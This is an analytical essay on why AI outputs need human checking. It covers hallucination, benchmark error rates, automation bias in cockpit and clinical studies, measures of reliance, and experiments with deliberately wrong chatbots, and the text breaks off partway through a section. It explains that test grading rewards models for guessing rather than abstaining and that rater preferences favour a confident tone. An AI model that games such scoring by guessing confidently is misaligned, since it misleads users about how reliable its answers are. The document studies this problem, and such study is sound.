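# Human Critical Assessment of AI Outputs: Over-Reliance, Automation Bias and the Role of the Humanities and Social Sciences

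## The claim that AI outputs need human assessment

Critical assessment of an AI output means judging whether it is true, well supported and fit for its purpose before accepting, correcting or rejecting it. Most of the outputs at issue come from large language models (models, for short), which are AI systems that are trained to continue text and that answer questions in fluent prose. People now put these answers into essays, court filings and news summaries. Many commentators hold that someone has to check the answers first, and some add that scholars of the humanities and social sciences, such as historians, philosophers and sociologists, should help.

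As an argument, the claim has five premises.

1. Model answers are sometimes wrong in ways the text does not show.
2. People often accept them without the scrutiny that would separate right answers from wrong ones.
3. People with the right knowledge, method and time can catch a useful share of the errors.
4. For some outputs, the right knowledge is that of the humanities and social sciences.
5. No automatic check can replace this human work.

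Conclusion: critical assessment by people, scholars of the humanities and social sciences among them, is necessary.

If premise 1 is true, there are errors for a checker to find. Under premise 2, that checking doesn't happen by itself. Part of the reason is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it, because looking for errors that nobody can find is a waste of time. Premise 4 introduces the role of scholars, and someone could accept the first three premises and still reject it. Premise 5 is the broadest claim, because it covers tools that nobody has built yet.

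The claim also depends on what "necessary" means. It could mean that no output is safe to use until a person has checked it. It could mean that only some kinds of output, such as court filings, are unsafe without a check, while others, such as birthday rhymes, are safe. Or it could mean that using AI is unsafe unless people check at some stage, for example by auditing samples or testing a model before a hospital adopts it, even if only the user reads most individual answers.

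The five premises, which concern answers that are sometimes wrong and people who often fail to check them, do not by themselves show that every output needs human assessment. That would also require any error, however small, to matter more than the effort of looking for it, which hardly anyone believes about an error in a rhyme. The claims that certain kinds of output need assessment and that the system as a whole does both remain open. A newspaper could act on either one alone, by checking every answer on legal matters without ever auditing its system, or by auditing the system without checking every legal answer.

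### How a model produces an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, hundreds of times for a long answer. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, when developers adjust it on a huge body of text so that it gives high probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust it further, partly using human ratings, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Many current systems also write out intermediate reasoning or search the web before they reply.

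OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining text carries no labels for true and false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. An isolated fact such as a pet's birthday follows no pattern, and a system could not learn to predict it from photographs of cats, however many it trained on. Models therefore learn fluency much more easily than isolated facts, which makes a well-written sentence poor evidence that its content is right.

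In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The real thesis, from 2001, is titled "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". ChatGPT got the university and the subject right and was one year off on the date, but it invented a title that sounds at least as plausible as the real one.

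A reader who did not already know that answer was wrong could not tell from its wording, and would need to check a library catalogue. Verification means comparing an output with something independent of it, such as a source, a calculation or a test, and is one part of critical assessment. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

### Why models guess

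Kalai and his co-authors trace hallucination to two causes, one in pretraining and the other in how developers grade their models. Kalai and two of his co-authors work at OpenAI.

For pretraining, they compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them truths from the training text and half falsehoods picked at random. Any base model can serve as a sorter. Count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible falsehoods, and as invalid otherwise. Then:

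err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the share of the pile that it sorts incorrectly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text.

If the model rates a falsehood above the threshold, it will produce that falsehood with at least that probability, so misclassifying a falsehood leads directly to false output. If it rates a truth too low, the missing probability goes to other statements. In a calibrated model, it cannot go to statements above the threshold, and only a little can go to truths below it, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

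A model cannot tell true from false claims about a birthday that never came up in its training text, for example, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern separates them. It will therefore produce false output even if every sentence in that text was true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had already shown that this holds whatever the model's architecture. The later paper reaches the same estimate of the error rate, which is roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should get Einstein's birthday right, because so many documents repeat it. Errors should therefore be most common on subjects with few written sources, where presumably few readers know enough to notice them.

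Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but the second cause, the way models are tested, discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, as many school exams do. Under that rule, even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine graded this way. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore teach them to guess.

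Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how large the effect can be. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini would come out ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

As a remedy, the paper proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then lose two points on average by answering, so it should abstain. Some tests, including *AA-Omniscience* (2025), already score a wrong guess lower than no answer.

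Grading explains why models answer when they should not, but their confident tone also comes from human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their judgments can favour answers that sound certain over answers that are accurate. Models do carry some information about their own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that the probabilities larger models assign to their answers are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But the prose a user reads need not reflect those probabilities.

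The same review describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and his co-authors reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because a database of questions and answers with a calculator attached could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Xu's group counts any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer as hallucination, which seems to include abstentions. The database example also settles little in practice, since nobody would pay for a system that declines nearly everything. Web search helps, but when it finds nothing firm, right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing over abstaining. Premise 1 depends on how many wrong answers the useful models give.

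### How often current models are wrong

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, is one of the newest broad tests of factual recall. It covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 25% therefore means that the model answered wrongly in a quarter of the cases where it did not give a fully correct answer, not that a quarter of all its answers were false.

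The lowest hallucination rate in the table is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the highest accuracy is 68%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, has the highest net score, 54, on a measure that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, Carbon gets about 59% of the questions right and just under 5% wrong, and mostly abstains on the rest. On the same assumption, Claude Fable 5.1, with a net score of 46, gets about 22% wrong, almost five times as many as Carbon, despite its higher accuracy.

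The trade-off in the exam analogy therefore still exists in the strongest systems. Anthropic reported the same pattern in its own models in September 2026. When answering factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones.

These questions are hard by design, and version 1.1 dropped the ones that had become too easy. Even so, the best net score has risen quickly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 33 on the older, easier version. Figures for ordinary use are harder to find. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are a poor guide to everyday conversations, because it chose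 cases that were prone to error. For an older model, GPT-5.2, the website Aigazine reports OpenAI's results on prompts meant to resemble normal use, in which 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. These figures are second-hand, and an AI system did the grading. Because a response contains many claims, a small error rate per claim becomes a larger one per response.

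How often a model hallucinates depends at least as much on the task as on the model. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a conversational test on stroke care, five of the models tested in June 2026 produced no hallucinations, whereas OpenAI's o3 had produced nine in October 2025. One of the five, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still made a critical mistake. The results for programming are less encouraging. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models name software packages that do not exist, and found rates between 3.63% and 5.02% of all packages mentioned. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%. The five models in that test are smaller or older than the current leaders, but people were using them this year.

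A 2024 study found hallucination rates of 58% to 88% when models answered questions about federal court cases. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that invented material appeared in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. The paper argues that people without a lawyer may fare worse, because a model can accept a mistaken legal premise in their question and build on it.

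Premise 1 is only that answers are sometimes wrong in ways the text does not show, and on this evidence it is true. Such errors are more common in some settings than in others. On some narrow medical tasks, an assessor may now read for a long time without finding a false statement, while a model that answers nearly every obscure question will produce many.

### Three kinds of fault

Rates like these mostly measure false statements, the kind of error that verification is best at catching. A reader can look up the thesis in the catalogue and see whether the title matches.

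A true statement can also mislead through what it emphasises or omits. Suppose a model summarises a drug trial and correctly reports that patients on the drug had fewer strokes, but leaves out that more of them died. A reader who checks each sentence against the trial report will find no mistake. To notice the omission, the reader has to judge which results mattered. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company treats avoiding framing that creates false impressions as separate from asserting only what the model takes to be true. Journalists at public broadcasters have also graded AI answers about the news for missing context as well as accuracy.

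Sometimes the information needed to assess an answer is not in the text. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Every sentence in the answer may be correct, and their formal definition of error does not cover the case because nothing in the question or the answer reveals the misunderstanding.

AI outputs can also contain claims that no source supports, which may be true or false. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested models that explore a database and report what they find, and looked for statements that were factually correct but could not have come from the data. Most of the models made none, and the others stayed below 5%. Such a statement is still a defect in a report on the data, because readers will take it for a finding. The same is true of a sound legal principle supported by an invented case. Looking for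 contrary evidence would not expose either problem, because there is none to find. The assessor has to ask where the claim came from and leave it out if nobody can say.

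## Over-reliance, automation bias and how they are measured

Faults like these do damage when someone accepts the text that contains them, and premise 2 is that people often do. Testing that premise takes some care because researchers use several terms for accepting too much, not all of which refer to the same behaviour.

### What the terms mean

In a hypothetical case, a patient arrives at a hospital with chest pain, a fever and shortness of breath, and a diagnostic program suggests pneumonia. The doctor finds that the X-ray and blood tests both fit and prescribes antibiotics, but the patient actually has a blood clot in the lung. Because the doctor followed a wrong suggestion after checking it carefully, the case is a good test of the terms "over-reliance" and "automation bias".

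Reliance means acting on an AI output, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a doctor might think little of an AI program but follow it because her hospital demands a written reason for every departure from it. A questionnaire about trust would then be a poor guide to whether she relies on the program.

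Over-reliance is harder to define. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives two common definitions: adopting an output that is wrong, and delegating to a system when one should not. By the first definition, the doctor over-relied, however careful she was. By the second, whether she over-relied depends on the program's record. If it diagnoses such patients better than she does, following it was reasonable, even though it was wrong this time. Under-reliance, which usually means rejecting an output that is right, has the same ambiguity. If the program had correctly suggested a clot and the doctor had stuck to pneumonia, she would have under-relied, even if she had excellent reasons. One source of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a system after seeing it make mistakes, even though it does better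 than they do.

Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. The doctor in the example was not complacent, because she looked. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has been reliable so far, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift.

Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The doctor's mistake looks like a commission error. It would have been an omission error if the program had been scanning charts for signs of clots and she had never considered a clot because no alert appeared.

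Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the person's reach. Suppose a doctor follows a program's suggestion and misses a clot. If a heart tracing on the next screen pointed to the clot and she never opened it, she showed weak automation bias, which they regard as a kind of negligence. If she read the tracing but let the program's suggestion override it, she showed strong automation bias, which can happen even when someone checks carefully. If nothing available pointed to a clot, she made a wrong diagnosis without automation bias. The paper also excludes errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system showed the strong form in 2003, when they accepted its threat classifications although they had noticed that some of its displays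 were wrong. The system fired on a British and an American aircraft, and three aircrew died.

Other researchers use the term "automation bias" more loosely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, applies it to the general tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Two papers can therefore both report automation bias but count different things.

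The remaining terms describe how much thinking a person hands over. Cognitive offloading means giving a tool a defined mental task while staying in charge of the reasoning, as when the doctor has software calculate a dose from the patient's weight. Cognitive surrender, a term from Shaw and Nave, who studied it in experiments on lay users, means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. Unlike the doctor, who examined the evidence, a colleague who copied a correct diagnosis from the program without reading the chart did surrender. Measures that count wrong answers would not detect this, because his diagnosis was correct.

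### The cockpit experiments

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In a flight simulation that Kathleen Mosier and colleagues ran in 1992, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots complied, whereas 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another simulation, in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they had five other fire indicators available. The pilots later wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

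In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people with an automated aid notice less than people without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

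Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events that it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without an aid. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six, even though their screens showed the correct reading.

Even so, the aided students did better overall. Subtracting the totals in the report shows where they gained and where they lost.

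| Events | Average number right with the aid | Average number right without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped the students on about eleven events and hurt them on about six. If it had failed on roughly one event in five and the students had behaved the same way, the net gain would have disappeared. That failure rate is a rough estimate, partly because the scoring was more lenient on the six silent events, where any response counted as noticing. A student who obeyed every prompt and otherwise did nothing would have scored 88. The aided group, which had accurate gauges to consult, scored less than one point higher.

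These students underrated both how many events the aid announced and how accurate its instructions were. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated on average that it announced about 81%. So people can underrate a machine and still rely on it too much. Skitka's explanations have more to do with effort and responsibility. People take short cuts, and they slack off when they share a task, even with a computer. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

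Some omission errors are defensible, because a student busy with a joystick could reasonably leave the gauges to an aid that is 94% reliable. The commission errors are harder to defend, since a glance at the gauge would have been enough to avoid them, though students who took part for course credit had little to lose by being wrong.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka looked for remedies. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction reduced errors of either kind. Students who were told that people tend to make commission and omission errors obeyed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the silent events.

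Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention explains much of both. A person with several tasks withdraws attention from the one that a machine seems to be handling. This explains why people miss events, and also why someone can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. If they are right, a record that someone opened the relevant file does not show that she weighed what was in it. Attention cannot fully explain automation bias, however. A 2017 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found the bias in people who had only one task, such as reading scans.

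Parasuraman and Manzey also trace both phenomena to excessive trust in the system. That is hard to reconcile with the students who underrated their aid, and Skitka and her colleagues found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers decide better than people. Publishing a system's error rate should help if the problem is excessive trust, but if the problem is the effort of checking, people may know the error rate and still not check.

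Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) examined 74 studies from healthcare and other fields in the best-known early review of the medical evidence. They pooled comparable clinical experiments and estimated that wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, compared with no advice. This is a relative increase, so if doctors alone make a wrong decision in 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%, a much smaller effect than in the cockpit experiment.

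All of this work predates chatbots and examined systems that issued short alerts or recommendations. Many people suspect that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Measuring reliance

Most of the recent experiments on reliance use a design called the judge-advisor system. The participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed the second.

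When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it outright. Suppose someone guesses that a tower is 100 metres tall, the AI says 150, and she settles on 130. She has moved 30 of a possible 50 metres, so the weight of advice is 0.6. This doesn't show whether she was right to follow the advice, because the result is the same whatever the tower's true height. If the tower is 150 metres tall, the advice cut her error from 50 metres to 20. If it is 90 metres tall, the advice raised her error from 10 metres to 40.

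Rates of agreement have the same weakness, as another invented case shows. A model supplies 100 claims for an article, of which 90 are true and 10 false. Ann accepts all of them. Ben rejects only the 10 false ones. Carla also rejects 10, but she picks them at random, so on average she rejects nine true claims and one false one. Ben and Carla both agree with the model 90% of the time, so their agreement rates don't show that only Ben distinguished true claims from false ones. Carla makes 82 correct decisions on average, fewer than the 90 Ann makes without checking anything.

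A more informative measure is the rate at which people follow right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Ben scores 100 points, while Ann and Carla both score zero. Skitka's aided students score about 29 points, since they responded correctly to 94% of the events on which the aid was right and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. But students without an aid responded correctly to 82% of those same events, so much of what looks like following good advice was probably the aided students doing what they would have done anyway.

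Max Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by counting only the cases in which the advice differs from the person's first answer and one of the two is right. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice. A person who always defers scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who never defers scores the reverse. A single average would hide the fact that someone who scores 0.8 and 0.3 makes good use of right advice but gives up most of her own right answers when the AI is wrong.

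Different measures can classify the same case differently. Suppose the doctor had already settled on pneumonia before the program suggested it. The traditional measure counts this as over-reliance because she ended up with the program's wrong answer. Schemmer's measure excludes the case because the program did not change her mind. A third scheme, from Cabitza and colleagues, classifies cases by whether technology dominates the person's decision, whether the effect is good or bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that when a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, the traditional view treats this as appropriate reliance, while Cabitza's scheme labels it "beneficial over-reliance". Readers comparing rates of over-reliance across studies first need to know which scheme each study used.

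Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants, and about a third simulated the AI. Such studies can show that a tendency exists, but the rates they report may not apply to an accountant or a nurse at work.

### When it makes sense to defer

Checking takes time, and a person who accepts an answer unchecked may have good reason to. Suppose the answer is wrong with probability p, and that a check would correct a wrong answer with probability d and so avoid a loss L. On average, the check then gains p·d·L. But checkers also make mistakes of their own. If they reject a right answer with probability f, at a loss M, this costs (1 − p)·f·M on average. With c as the cost of the check itself, checking pays if:

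p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M > c

Suppose a travel agency uses a model to answer customers' questions about visas. One answer in ten is wrong, and staff who check the answers correct 60% of the wrong ones. Each wrong answer that reaches a customer costs the agency 500 euros, and each check costs 20 euros in staff time. If staff never reject a right answer, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 500 = 30 euros, which is more than it costs. But if they wrongly "correct" 5% of the right answers, also at a loss of 500 euros each, the saving falls by 0.9 × 0.05 × 500 = 22.50 euros to 7.50 euros, which is less than the cost of the check. Checking saves the agency money only if staff wrongly change less than about 2% of the right answers.

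Premise 3 enters the calculation through d and f. If d is zero, no check is worth its cost, however often the model is wrong. The stakes matter just as much. If a mistake cost 50,000 euros and the staff never rejected a right answer, checking would pay even with one wrong answer in a thousand, since the average gain would again be 30 euros. This supports the claim that certain kinds of output need a check. People already seem to make a rough version of this calculation. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a mistake would have serious consequences, as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

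This calculation is harder in practice because users rarely know p for the answer in front of them. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on an obscure subject. The loss may also fall on someone else. A consultant who skips a check saves her own time but leaves the client with the risk, so what is rational for her may be bad overall.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same evidence and knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right. People over-rely if they follow the AI more often than this decision-maker would, and under-rely if they follow it less often.

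Another example with invented numbers shows what this changes. A doctor's diagnosis differs from a program's for 100 patients, and in each case one of the two is right. In 60 of the cases, which anyone can recognise from the scan, the program has a 90% chance of being right. In the other 40, its chance is 40%. The ideal decision-maker follows the program in the 60 cases and the doctor in the other 40. Doctor A follows the program in the same 60 cases, but also in 20 of the other 40. Doctor B follows it in 60 cases that she picks at random from all 100.

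| Decision-maker | Times the program's answer is chosen | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 60 | 6 | 78 |
| Always follows the program | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Doctor A | 80 | 18 | 74 |
| Doctor B | 60 | 18 | 54 |

If over-reliance means accepting wrong output, even the ideal decision-maker over-relies six times, and the two doctors look equally bad. Guo and colleagues distinguish the doctors by measuring two kinds of loss. A defers too often and loses four correct diagnoses as a result, which they call reliance loss. B defers as often as she should but in the wrong cases, and loses 24, which they call discrimination loss. Telling A how accurate the program is might help her. A warning to trust it less would not help B, who needs to get better at recognising which cases the program handles badly.

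The framework also reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. People with an AI's help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should follow it more. When researchers look at individual decisions, though, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should follow it less. Both findings can hold for someone like Doctor B, who would do better by always following the program and better still by choosing more accurately when to follow it.

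Unlike the formula for checking, this account leaves out the effort of examining the evidence. Its ideal decision-maker has already examined every case without effort, and she knows the exact odds, which no real doctor does. The two approaches are compatible, because the ability to tell good advice from bad determines d and f. Both are harder to apply to chatbots. As Ibrahim and colleagues note, a model's answer may be partly right, or may concern a matter of taste or a life choice with no agreed standard. A user may keep half of the answer and rewrite the rest, whereas Guo's decision-maker has to pick one of two answers. People also often turn to a chatbot before they have formed any view, so there is no initial answer to compare with the final one.

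## How lay users accept or check model answers

Chatbot users usually can't check an answer at a glance, as the students in Skitka's study could by looking at a gauge. They have to work out the answer themselves, look it up or take it on trust. Several recent experiments test premise 2 on members of the public in this position. The researchers mostly plant the errors themselves so that they know which answers are wrong.

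### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The experiments used seven reworded puzzles so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

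In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a university laboratory. About two-thirds of them had a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the obvious but wrong answer about half the time, at random, and the right answer otherwise, always with a short justification.

Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its incorrect ones. The difference of 12.9 percentage points measures how well they told good advice from bad. It is less than half the difference for Skitka's students in the gauge task.

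The table shows how often people solved the puzzles in Study 1 and in Study 3, a later experiment that added rewards. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of answers the chatbot would have to get right for people to do as well with it as without it, if their behavior didn't change.

| Group | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
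|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Study 3, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Participants chose whether to open the chat, but the percentages from Study 1 suggest that those who opened it were no worse at puzzles than those who didn't. When the chatbot was right, participants opened it on 54.4% of puzzles and took its answer in 92.7% of those cases, which accounts for about 50 points of their 71% success rate. The remaining 21 points must come from the puzzles on which they left the chat closed, so they solved about 45% of those by themselves. The group without AI solved almost exactly the same share, which means that the people who opened the chat would also have solved about 45% alone. They solved at most 20% when they saw a wrong answer, so the wrong answers made them miss more than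 half of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

Even so, the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted errors were the ones people tend to make unaided, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already worked out that the ball costs 10 cents and then saw the same answer in the chat would count as following a wrong answer, though the chatbot hadn't misled her. On the figures above, only about a third of the accepted wrong answers replaced a right one. The chatbot may still have given such participants false reassurance. Average confidence was 77 out of 100 with AI and 65 without it, and participants with AI did not become reliably less confident when they received more wrong answers.

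This also makes it hard to say how many people "surrendered". Shaw and Nave count a case as cognitive surrender when someone accepts a wrong answer, and as cognitive offloading when someone rejects a wrong answer and then gets the puzzle right. Across all their experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, 73.2% of cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. People who accept a wrong answer after a good deal of scrutiny are also counted as surrendering, so the woman with the 10-cent ball would count even if she had spent five minutes on the puzzle.

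Shaw and Nave's broader theory goes further beyond their data. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Their theory adds a System 3, artificial cognition. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both work, Shaw and Nave consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two. Seven puzzles provide little support for such a broad claim. They also regard surrender as broader than automation bias, because the user stops deliberating altogether. But the experiments did not observe deliberation, and they measured something close to the commission errors in the cockpit studies.

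### Was it a mistake to rely on the chatbot?

A chatbot rigged to get half of its answers wrong is much worse than the ones people normally use, and people who have learned to trust good chatbots will do badly with it. Even so, averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, participants with AI in Study 1 solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. The chatbot would have had to be wrong almost two-thirds of the time before people were better off without it. An ordinary chatbot would presumably do far better on puzzles like these, so the habit of accepting its answers would help people much more. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not inherently irrational.

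Whether accepting the answers was reasonable matters little for premise 2, however, because a policy can be sensible on average and still let most errors through. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and people accepted four-fifths of its errors, they would do very well overall but still accept four wrong answers in every hundred.

In Study 2, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They opened the chatbot slightly less often than those with unlimited time, on 49.9% of puzzles compared with 53.9%. Among people who used it at least twice, those in a hurry solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, far more than the 46.9% that people with unlimited time solved without it. When it was wrong, the hurried users solved only 12.1%. People with a deadline therefore have good reason to use a reliable chatbot, but they are very unlikely to notice when it is wrong.

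Study 3 tested whether people would check more if they had a reason to. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they had not just become more suspicious of every answer. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 35 points, compared with about 8 in the other group.

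Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so nobody can tell which caused the effect. The feedback may have mattered more, because a person who follows the chatbot and then sees "incorrect" learns that it makes mistakes. Outside a laboratory, few people find out so quickly that an answer was wrong.

The rewarded group also solved many more puzzles on its own, so wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered its success rate considerably. It solved 64.2% without AI and 45.5% when the AI was wrong, a drop of about 19 points, compared with about 12 for the unrewarded group. These comparisons are rough because each participant in Study 3 had only one puzzle without AI. But a chatbot that was right half the time gave the rewarded group no overall advantage, while it helped people who were making less effort, so the same tool can be useful to a tired user but not to an attentive one.

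Across the three experiments, wrong answers misled people more if they said they trusted AI, and less if they scored higher on a short reasoning test or said they enjoyed effortful thinking. These are correlations, so they don't establish that lowering someone's trust would make them better at catching errors.

### Saying "I don't know"

A person who doubts an answer but has no better one can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people that option in five experiments. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong.

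Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but Step 3.5 Flash answered that she drives a Fiat 500. In July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 answered that she drives a scooter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 that she drives a different Toyota, and Gemini 3.5 Flash that she has no car of her own. A user who asked two of these models would have had good reason to doubt both. The experiments show what people do when a model fails, but they are a poor guide to how often current models fail, because the three newer models often got the other five questions right.

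In Study 1a, participants could ask the model each question. They said "I don't know" or left the answer blank on 6% of questions, compared with 36% for participants without AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed wrong answers saved from the first experiment. Participants in Study 1b said "I don't know" or left the answer blank on 3% of questions with AI, compared with 44% without it.

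The next three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, the researchers reminded them of this rule at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results.

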